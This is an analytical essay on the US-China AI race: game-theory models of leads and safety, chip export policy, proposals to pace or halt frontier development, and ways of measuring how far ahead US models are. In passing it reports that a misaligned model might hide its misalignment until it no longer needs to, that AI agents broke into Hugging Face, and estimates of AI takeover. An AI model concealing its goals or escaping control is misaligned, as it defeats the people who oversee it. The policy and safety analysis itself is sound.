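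Carlsmith contrasts burning a lead with dropping out of the race. A developer that drops out slows down even though it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that risks destroying humanity. It could still do safety research for everyone. Burning a lead lets a developer keep its place, but Carlsmith warns that if everyone races ahead to build a lead to burn, nobody may get much of one.

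### Safety as a function of the lead

A mathematical version of the argument predates the present rivalry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a safety level of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

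Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader can be careful only up to the point where the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability and s its safety level. To win, the second team must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and that is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. So the second team holds back as long as

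s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety level is therefore its margin divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. If enmity is 0.5, the same margin allows 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 40 percent. Suppose the leader tried for 0.8 at that lower enmity. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the second team, while a victory for the leader would be worth only 0.4 to it. It would therefore lower its safety level to win, and the leader would have to lower its own to stay ahead.

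In this model, halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead, and a policy can change both. If export controls raised the American margin from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, but the coalition strategies would do little of this with China before it gave in.

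Disaster is also more likely with more teams. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five teams, because the best two of five are usually closer together. This favors bringing American companies under one law or into one project. It also makes a wide lead over China less likely, because so many companies there build models that one of them is likely to be close behind.

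Knowing who is ahead makes the race more dangerous on average. In the same two-team race, if neither team knew its own capability or its rival's, both would choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster would be one in two. But a leader that knows its margin is larger than 0.5 can take more precautions than it would without that knowledge. The strategy of spending a lead on safety is meant for a leader in that position.

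The model leaves out a great deal. The teams choose only once, so a leader cannot spend part of its lead and keep the rest. Nobody can convert a margin of 0.3 into months. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a lagging Chinese lab is dangerous only because it puts pressure on the leader. A real lagging lab could also deploy an unsafe system of its own.

### When the follower gambles

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds multiple periods and allows either side to cause a disaster. Two states gradually learn about a technology, partly by luck. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful but risky version, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait and learn more. A state that has mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. A disaster harms both states and is always worse for them than losing the race.

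A longer lead is not always safer. If the follower is far behind, or would not mind losing very much, it waits, and the lead keeps the overall risk down. But a capable follower that is only somewhat behind and strongly opposed to the leader cuts corners on safety for a chance of winning, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case, the overall risk would be lower if the follower caught up, because it could then compete without cutting as many corners.

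This is awkward for a leader that wants to use its lead to pause for safety. Each month of pausing brings the follower closer, and a follower that had no hope of winning may get close enough for gambling to make sense. Chinese labs are capable and only months behind, which seems closer to the dangerous middle than to a safe distance. But the model has just three levels of knowledge, so it can't show how many months are too few.

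Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Just above that level, a safer outcome is possible in which the follower waits. Lowering that version's risk from slightly above 17 percent to slightly below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, though further improvements reduce the danger again. A short pause that makes AI look only just safe enough to use could in principle be worse than no pause.

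People behave somewhat like the follower in this model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to what their opponent had just done. Volunteers in a game have far less to lose than governments, but the result makes it harder to assume that a follower will wait patiently while the leader pauses.

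A leader could also give the follower a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a draft, studies a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange. Paying the follower to stay out works less well, because once the leader is far enough ahead it has no reason to keep paying, and the follower knows this from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

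When even modest advances are valuable and being first matters a great deal, such a deal works only if the follower is close enough to force the leader to bargain, but presumably not so close that it would rather try to win. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal when China has clearly lost. By Stafford and Trager's logic, China would then have little means of making the United States honor the deal, and good reason to doubt the offer.

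Secrecy makes all of this harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to the paper, the companies can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A leader that uses its lead to slow down on its own also needs to know what its rival can do. If it pauses for six months because it believes it is two years ahead, but a Chinese lab has an unreleased model only four months behind, it loses the lead before the pause ends.

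## Staying as far ahead as possible without slowing down

A country that pauses AI development can lose its lead if it has misjudged its rival. Never pausing avoids that risk, and has been roughly the US government's position since January 2025. On this view, the United States should get as far ahead in AI as it can and should not give up any of its lead for the sake of caution. Its best-known defenders are President Trump and David Sacks, a technology investor who used to advise the White House on AI and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology.

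### Dominance as official policy

In his first week back in office, Trump repealed President Biden's main order on AI and issued one meant to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a commentary from the free-market R Street Institute, welcomes this as a break with a "fear-based" approach.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) turned the aim into a program. Sacks signed it with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. They open with Trump's statement that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and they compare the contest with China to the space race.

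The first part of the program is deregulation. Federal agencies would revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and could withhold some funds from states with burdensome AI laws. The second part is construction, mainly of data centers, chip factories and the power supply for both. The third is foreign policy. The government would export American AI to allies, enforce export controls more strictly and resist Chinese influence in international bodies.

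The plan also calls for investment in ways to understand and control AI systems, and for tests of frontier models for national security risks. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio also want "constant vigilance" against unforeseen dangers. But the plan puts the research on understanding and control under the heading "Accelerate AI Innovation". Under this policy, safety research has to keep up with development, which Amodei wants to slow until the research catches up.

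### The case for keeping every month

The main argument is that the lead is small and that regulation is the most likely way to lose it. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could give China the lead. The longest waiting period that Amodei has since proposed, 90 days, is a third to a half of the lead Sacks estimated.

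The lead may have been even smaller by July. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that it had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new releases from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which owns the newspaper he writes for. This supports Sacks's claim that there is little lead to spare, but it does not fit well with his claim about regulation. Some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. Nearly all of it disappeared without Congress passing any law to slow American labs, and Chow attributes China's gains to better algorithms and a fast-follower strategy. New regulation therefore does not explain the loss so far, though it could still reduce the lead that remains.

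Comparisons of public models may also understate the lead. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. If those models are far better than the public ones, a Chinese lab that matches the best public American model is still well behind the frontier. A developer can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so the hidden part of the lead might keep growing as long as nobody makes the developer wait.

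Chinese labs may have unreleased models as well, so it is hard to know how much to add to the lead. A larger lead would also be a reason to worry less about slowing down. The employees do not want to release these models because they think the models are unsafe, which is the problem people want to use a lead to solve.

The third argument is about markets. The plan claims that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Once a foreign bank or ministry has built its systems on one country's chips and models, switching is expensive, and its engineers and regulators get used to how those products work. An early lead in customers can therefore outlast a lead in quality. The White House press release *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Rubio as wanting the world to continue "to run on American technology". The official web summary of *America's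 AI Action Plan* refers to turning the present advantage into "an enduring global alliance".

This is a good argument against slowing the sale and use of American AI, but a weaker one against slowing frontier research, since a country could slow its research and keep selling the models it already has, as Parrack suggests. The US government has not followed the argument consistently. It was blocking allies from the most powerful American models in the same month that Chow found Washington debating both how tightly to control access to such models and how to get more of the world to use American AI.

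### Selling China chips, or refusing to

People who want the widest possible lead disagree about whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei about this all year, as Parekh notes, and was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026.

The case for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that it keeps China dependent on them. The chips come with software called CUDA, and many AI developers have written their programs for it. Moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. As long as Chinese labs can buy from Nvidia, many will, which leaves Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, with fewer orders, less money for research, and fewer programmers finding faults in its software. If Washington stops the sales, Huawei gets one of the world's largest AI markets almost to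 itself. It can use the revenue to improve its chips and then sell them in the countries where the United States wants to set the standards.

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and called the controls a failure. That July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology while keeping the best ones back. Sacks defended limited sales at the time as a way to deny Huawei the Chinese market. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers.

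The other side would sell China nothing useful. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also criticized the Biden administration for not acting quickly or decisively enough. By then, Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China or other restricted countries. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic warns that an authoritarian victory would come "on the back of American compute". The Action Plan is mostly on this side too. It applies the ecosystem argument to allies and partners, while Lutnick and Huang extend it to China.

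Dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply. China has already seen Washington do that, so it has good reason to keep supporting Huawei however many Nvidia chips Chinese companies buy. Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips, which suggests that the dependence is already weakening. Huang could answer that the export controls caused this.

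Whether it is wise to sell chips to China depends largely on when the contest will be decided. A Chinese lab can train models on an American chip as soon as it is installed, while the benefits of dependence on American chips build up over many years. Amodei expects the critical period to be over by about 2030, and on that timetable selling chips looks like a serious mistake. Huang's argument is much stronger if AI resembles telephone networks or operating systems, with countries competing for customers over decades. Both men's companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the models that Chinese labs would train on them.

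### The reaction to the call for pacing

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown the day after Amodei published his September essay. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He also said "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). Relying on a president's judgment would leave him free to stop a dangerous project, but a company could not know in advance what would make him do it, or whether he would stop its competitors too.

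In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) makes the fullest case that pacing would help Beijing. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He argues that Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan requires someone to be in charge of a model and able to withdraw it, which is impossible once the weights are public. China is already ahead in open models, and Leavy reports three billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's Qwen.

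Leavy is probably right that strict rules about withdrawing models would hurt American open-weight developers, and the Action Plan also describes open models as strategically valuable. But his two ways of winning conflict. If an American lab published the weights of its best model, Chinese labs could download it and build their next one from it. Qwen's success also suggests that a country can win users without having the best model, so that a lead of a few months at the frontier matters less for winning them.

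Amodei replies that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, since any slowdown without China would be shorter than the lead. That depends on how large the lead is, and Chow's estimate of "weeks" would leave almost no time for a slowdown. Stanciuc points out that the call for pacing came from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of the models the United States is relying on to win. OpenAI's chief scientist had said a few days earlier that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed.

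Sacks's main charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competition. In late November, he said Amodei's proposals would create fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use. Vice President Vance had made a similar argument in February 2025, before the call for pacing, when he said onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents.

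In September Sacks had also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in The Patriot Post, includes the retort that the companies want the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". This worry is fair, because competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly can also spend less and keep their customers, whatever their reasons for agreeing.

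Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply, though Anthropic's first steps support Sacks's point that a company can slow down without permission. Amodei also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. On fixed costs, he describes his outline as legislation for frontier AI. A law that covered only the largest developers would exempt most of the small models Sacks mentions. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially open-weight ones. If lawmakers covered those models too, Sacks's objection about fixed costs would apply.

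*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks went further and suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had started the public alarm that month, was "orchestrated". Even if he were right, that would not change what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

Some people who don't want AI development to go faster also suspect Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf sees the same self-interest that Sacks does but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. He considers an unregulated race the worst possible arrangement and doubts that the industry should police itself.

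The government chose to let AI companies police themselves. On September 29, six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei welcomed the accord because it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but he still wanted a law, which did not exist by early December.

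### What the lead is for

Amodei and Sacks would presumably both be pleased if the American lead grew to two years. Amodei would then want to use perhaps six months of it to make AI safer, but Sacks's argument gives no reason to use any. If being ahead brings customers, influence over standards and military strength, each month given up is a loss, and a government that aims to "maintain" dominance never has months to spare.

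The two camps can still work together on widening the lead, at least where they agree about chips. A later president who inherited a two-year lead could use some of it to slow AI development, but that would be harder if the government had no legal means of making its companies comply. Amodei wants those means in place before anyone needs them.

People disagree about whether to slow down because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. If Trump is right that the disasters people fear won't happen, slowing down gains nothing. Sacks argued in August 2025 that predictions of an intelligence explosion had turned out wrong. His argument is less convincing now that recursive self-improvement has begun.

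The position is most coherent if AI is an important but fairly ordinary technology. Market share then matters a lot, and Huang's case for selling chips is strongest. But the United States would then lose only some customers from a delay of a few months, which could hardly decide the contest. Leavy's warning holds only if AI is so powerful that whoever reaches superintelligence first has won. An AI that powerful would also be very dangerous if its developers could not control it, and the OpenAI executives Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned in November that even a perfectly aligned one might be beyond human control.

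## The case that leads are too short and agreement is needed

Amodei and Sacks disagree about what an American lead in AI is for, but both think it is worth having. Many people who want an agreement with China are less sure. Some say that rivals catch up within months, so the leader never has time to be careful. Others say that nobody knows how to control very powerful AI, so it hardly matters who builds it first. The two arguments often appear in the same essay, but they are different. A five-year lead would largely answer the worry about rivals, but it would be little help to a country that had no idea how to control its own AI.

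### Why a short lead may protect nobody

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, observes in Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* that the United States has repeatedly seemed to pull ahead, only for China to close the gap. American companies oppose regulation because they say it would make them lose ground to China. Rogoff replies that if China can "eventually mimic or steal every major US breakthrough", a permanent race is likely to end in disaster. He concludes that lasting safety will require some international cooperation, as it did with nuclear weapons.

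For the argument to work in full, five things have to be true:

1. When one country makes an advance in AI, its rivals match it within months by copying it, stealing it or discovering it for themselves.
2. The rivals keep advancing when the leader slows down.
3. Making very powerful AI safe takes longer than those few months.
4. An unsafe system endangers everyone, whichever country builds it.
5. An agreement could slow all the rivals for longer than a lead would last.

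If rivals catch up quickly and don't slow down when the leader does, a leader that slows down alone will soon be level with competitors that took no precautions, and its caution will have protected nobody. Anyone can check how fast rivals catch up by looking at past models. Whether they would slow down with the leader is also a factual question, but no leader has yet slowed down enough to test it properly. The argument's other premises are forecasts about science and politics, and people who agree on all the data can still disagree about them.

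Rogoff's word "eventually" rules out a permanent lead, but Amodei wants a lead only for the few years he considers critical. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, which would rule out Amodei's plan too. They think a deal between the United States and China alone would fail for the same reason once the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. They therefore want every country to take part.

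China would need six months to reach the present American frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence. A short lead is much more worrying if the next model might be dangerous than if dangerous systems are still three years away. With three years left, the United States could pause for six months and resume roughly level with China, and although it would have lost its lead, nobody would yet have built anything catastrophic.

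Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks six months would not be enough for the safety work. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says it will probably take more than a year, and that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. They also can't simply fix failures as they appear, because a model smart enough to know that it is misaligned may hide this until it no longer needs to.

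The claim that rivals would keep advancing if American labs slowed down is less secure, because labs that mainly copy American work would slow down too. Only labs that make the discoveries themselves could continue at full speed. Rogoff stresses imitation and theft, and a cautious leader is better off if rivals advance that way than if they make their own discoveries.

Kokotajlo has changed his advice partly for this reason. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to match it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, describes the options that Kokotajlo's group published in August. The government could temporarily pause frontier development or cap the level of risk that outside assessors would accept. It could require companies to spend, say, 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety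 research that others can inspect. Or it could let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which is several times the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed.

This works only while China is behind. A lab that has caught up has nobody left to copy, so it has to either slow down by choice or keep advancing on its own. A country could therefore slow down by somewhat more than its nominal lead, but it would eventually need China's cooperation.

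### Why a long lead may not help either

*The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), Tegmark's reply to the entente strategy, is the best-known statement of the argument about control. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the race to artificial general intelligence a suicide race because developers are closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it. He also thinks that if the West races, China is virtually certain to race too, and both will cut corners.

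Tegmark argues that most alignment work trains a model not to say harmful things, which is different from giving it harmless goals. He expected the first general AI to be a language model connected to memory, programming tools and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. Less than two years later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that he was right to worry about these systems.

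He also challenges AI companies to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He says any company that claims to have a secret plan is lying, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner to keep control. This isn't quite right, because a company could have reasons for secrecy besides commercial ones. One commenter under the essay had held back the details of an alignment method because explaining how to align AI agents also meant explaining how to build them, and a company could do the same.

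Tegmark wants countries to build "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft. Regulators already require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001 percent per hour, and he would require a similar numerical guarantee for general AI. Companies could not release a general AI system without that guarantee, and the standards would also restrict development.

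This plan begins with each country restraining its own companies, rather than with a treaty. Tegmark told commenters that the United States and China would each do this out of self-interest, since neither government wants one of its companies to build something that removes it from power, and that both would then have good reason to make other countries follow. His argument therefore supports stopping at home whatever the rival does, while the argument about short leads supports stopping only if the rival stops too.

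This argument depends on governments being nearly certain that they would lose control. Several commenters pointed out that racing can still be rational for a government that is unsure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whoever builds general AI has an 80 percent chance of losing control of it. An American government values that outcome at 0, success by the United States at 1 and success by China at 0.2. If China is certain to go ahead, staying out is worth 0.04 to the United States (20 percent of 0.2), while racing and winning is worth 0.2 (20 percent of 1). But if both countries holding back is worth 0.8, the United States should stay out once it thinks there is more than about a 21 percent chance that China will too. An agreement is useful because it could raise that chance.

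Other commenters thought the odds were better than Tegmark believes. One argued that developers could keep AI agents aligned at little extra cost by training them to follow instructions and reminding them often of their purpose. Another asked whether a larger lead would give the leader enough time to develop AI safely, a possibility the essay does not consider. If the control problem takes two years to solve, a three-year lead could be decisive, but if it takes thirty years, no plausible lead would be long enough. Tegmark does not show that it will take decades. He relies on his own knowledge of the field and on how little progress it had made by 2024.

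Commenters also criticized the idea of tool AI. Tegmark defines it as AI that people can control, so telling governments to build only tool AI is close to telling them to build AI safely. A program that predicts protein shapes clearly qualifies, but it is much harder to say whether a general assistant does. Someone could also use even a well-controlled assistant to help build a system that nobody controls.

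### A national project or an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, shares Tegmark's pessimism about control but gives agreements a larger role. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI.

Under a US National Project, Washington would become heavily involved in AI development, race to superintelligence and use it to control AI worldwide. The team bases this scenario on proposals by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Under an Off Switch and Halt, countries would build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and would eventually use them, possibly for decades. Light-Touch resembles the present, with companies in charge and governments mostly watching. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries keep one another's AI weak by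 threatening to attack any project that looks too dangerous.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian or otherwise harmful order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project scores badly because seven things have to go right. The United States would have to stay ahead, keep its most powerful AI away from terrorists, avoid a war and overcome any hardware or software limits. It would also have to keep control of the AI it built, turn its technical superiority into a decisive strategic advantage and prevent anyone at home from using the project to seize power. A lead helps with some of these steps but does little to prevent a war or a coup. If each step had an independent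 80 percent chance of success, all seven would succeed only about 21 percent of the time.

But a halt also needs many things to go right, and the table makes that hard to see. The ratings are the team's own judgments, and the low risk ratings for a halt seem to apply to one that works. The team lists "difficult to implement" separately, as a drawback. A failed halt could leave countries racing again, perhaps with less trust than before, so the low ratings are a strong reason to try a halt only if it has a reasonable chance of lasting.

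For now, MIRI asks only that governments build the off switch, whether or not they ever use it. Someone who expects alignment to go well could still support this as insurance, and the switch would also help against terrorists and others who misuse AI.

Scher and his coauthors, from the same team, have drafted the agreement. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in everyone else. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since otherwise developers could make AI steadily more capable without exceeding the limit.

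Scher and colleagues admit that the deal would give up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, and that governments do not yet have the will to agree to it. They still think it is worthwhile because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, far more than any regulator would accept from a nuclear power station. Supporters of the entente see losing the lead as a reason to reject the deal, while MIRI considers it a small loss compared with the danger of winning a race to build AI that nobody can control.

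### Plan A: slow down together until 2040

Most people who want an agreement are asking for less than a decades-long halt. The most detailed plan for a shorter slowdown is Plan A, the course recommended in *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and their four co-authors call the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

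An American president proposes the deal in 2029. China accepts because it also fears losing control of AI and because it is behind. Both countries pause new training runs but keep using existing models, and most of the world joins them within a year. Research resumes in 2030 at a controlled speed. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries pause again and put huge numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment. They continue toward superintelligence only when they understand how to make it safe, and the plan allows the pause to last indefinitely if they never do.

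The researchers building these systems would have to work in the open. Kokotajlo said companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" (Axios' *First look*), though customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices and see whether a company had given its AI hidden loyalties. Because everyone could read the research, companies in many countries would catch up with the frontier.

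Plan A calls for narrowing the American lead over China. Amodei thinks the world is safer if democracies are far ahead of China, but Kokotajlo fears any large gap, because a few companies or one president could end up in command of an army of AI systems far more capable than anyone else's. According to Hamamoto, the plan would give the United States 35 percent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. The American advantage over China in compute would shrink from roughly seven to one, on Wang's figures, to less than two to one.

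MIRI's draft would restrict research on algorithms, while Plan A would publish it. But Plan A also warns that nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public, so it would have countries make progress mainly by using more compute, which they can switch off. Plan A says an indefinite halt might even be better than its own proposal, but it chooses a slower approach to superintelligence because it predicts that a complete halt would collapse within a decade or so. By then, alignment researchers would have learned less, since they would have had only older models to study.

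If the slowdown collapsed, the new race could be faster than the old one, because both countries would have ten or even a hundred times more compute by then. The plan therefore has the United States build new data centers in Mongolia and China build new ones in Canada, where the rival's forces could reach them. If one country broke the deal, both would lose the compute they had added.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that this would deter the United States. The US could copy out its models and algorithms before anyone destroyed the data centers, and it would still be ahead of China afterward. The deal would then depend on both governments remaining convinced that a very fast intelligence explosion was too dangerous, which could change with a new president or if public support for a pause faded. This is a serious weakness, but a plan to use a lead for safety work shares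 it, since a new president could just as easily abandon that plan.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the risk under an agreement, Plan A, with the risk under Plan B, in which the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the longer lead to work on safety. His median estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI is 28 percent under Plan A, 50 percent under Plan B, and 75 percent if companies keep racing at nearly full speed. One likely reason for the difference is that Plan A allows more time. Lifland expects the most dangerous stretch, from AI that can automate programming to AI that could take over, to last about six years under Plan A and two or three under Plan B.

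Lifland puts the chance of losing control to AI under Plan A, which he recommends, at more than one in four. He is "very much not confident" in his exact figures, only in the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than the plans that rely on a lead or on racing. That caution is sensible. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, and in 2025 Greenblatt gave 7 percent for a takeover under a similar plan. They all helped write Plan A, so their preference for it is unsurprising, but even their estimates imply that serious risk would remain under an agreement.

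The estimates also assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Plan A has only an estimated 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, compared with 8 to 15 percent for Plan B and 25 to 50 percent for a continued race.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development. Hamamoto, who reports this, adds that Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September. The employees addressed the government rather than their own managers, which makes sense if they believe that no company can slow the frontier by itself. But signing the letter doesn't require accepting Plan A's schedule or its view that China should be allowed to catch up.

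### Would an agreement last any longer?

The leaks that shorten leads would also threaten an agreement, and each side would be tempted to cheat. A government that secretly broke Plan A could even read the published research. Supporters answer that a frontier model also requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Only a few factories make them, and about 99 percent of the computing power that matters is in data centers too large to hide easily, according to 80,000 Hours. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports a calculation that a country hiding the last 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage from them.

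This is consistent with the claim that China catches up quickly. China stays within months of the frontier with perhaps a seventh of America's compute, and a secret project would have far less than that. But it means that the case for an agreement, like the case for export controls, depends on chips being scarce and hard to hide.

Chips may not remain a good bottleneck. One of Tegmark's commenters expected that within about ten years, better hardware and algorithms would let people train dangerous AI in small private data centers and eventually on home computers. Governments enforcing a ban would then have to monitor, and perhaps confiscate, ordinary computers. Alexander agrees that a deal between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible once a university has enough hardware to train such AI. He also notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, although the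 START treaties between Washington and Moscow survived for decades. He concludes that countries need to get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two. Plan A could just about meet that deadline, but MIRI's halt might have to last well beyond it.

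## How long American leads have lasted

Critics of relying on a lead say that China matches American advances within months, while Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. The models that American and Chinese companies have released since 2023 offer evidence on both claims, but the measured gap depends on the index used. In July 2026, one analyst found a Chinese model about six weeks behind on one index and about five months behind on another.

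### Turning test scores into months

The longest record comes from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single scale. It uses many because each is useful only for a while, and because developers don't run every model on every benchmark. Early models fail nearly everything on a hard benchmark, and later models solve nearly everything on an easy one.

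The index gets around this with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a. A model's expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, so a benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once.

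Anthropic uses a version of this scale for its own models. A model with slightly under 130 points on that version is expected to score 50 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude 3 Opus's overall capability implied a score just below 50 percent, and it scored 50.4.

Points on Epoch's scale have no natural meaning, but the frontier's past pace gives a sense of their size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Over those 14 months, the frontier rose by an average of about one point every three weeks, though it moved in jumps.

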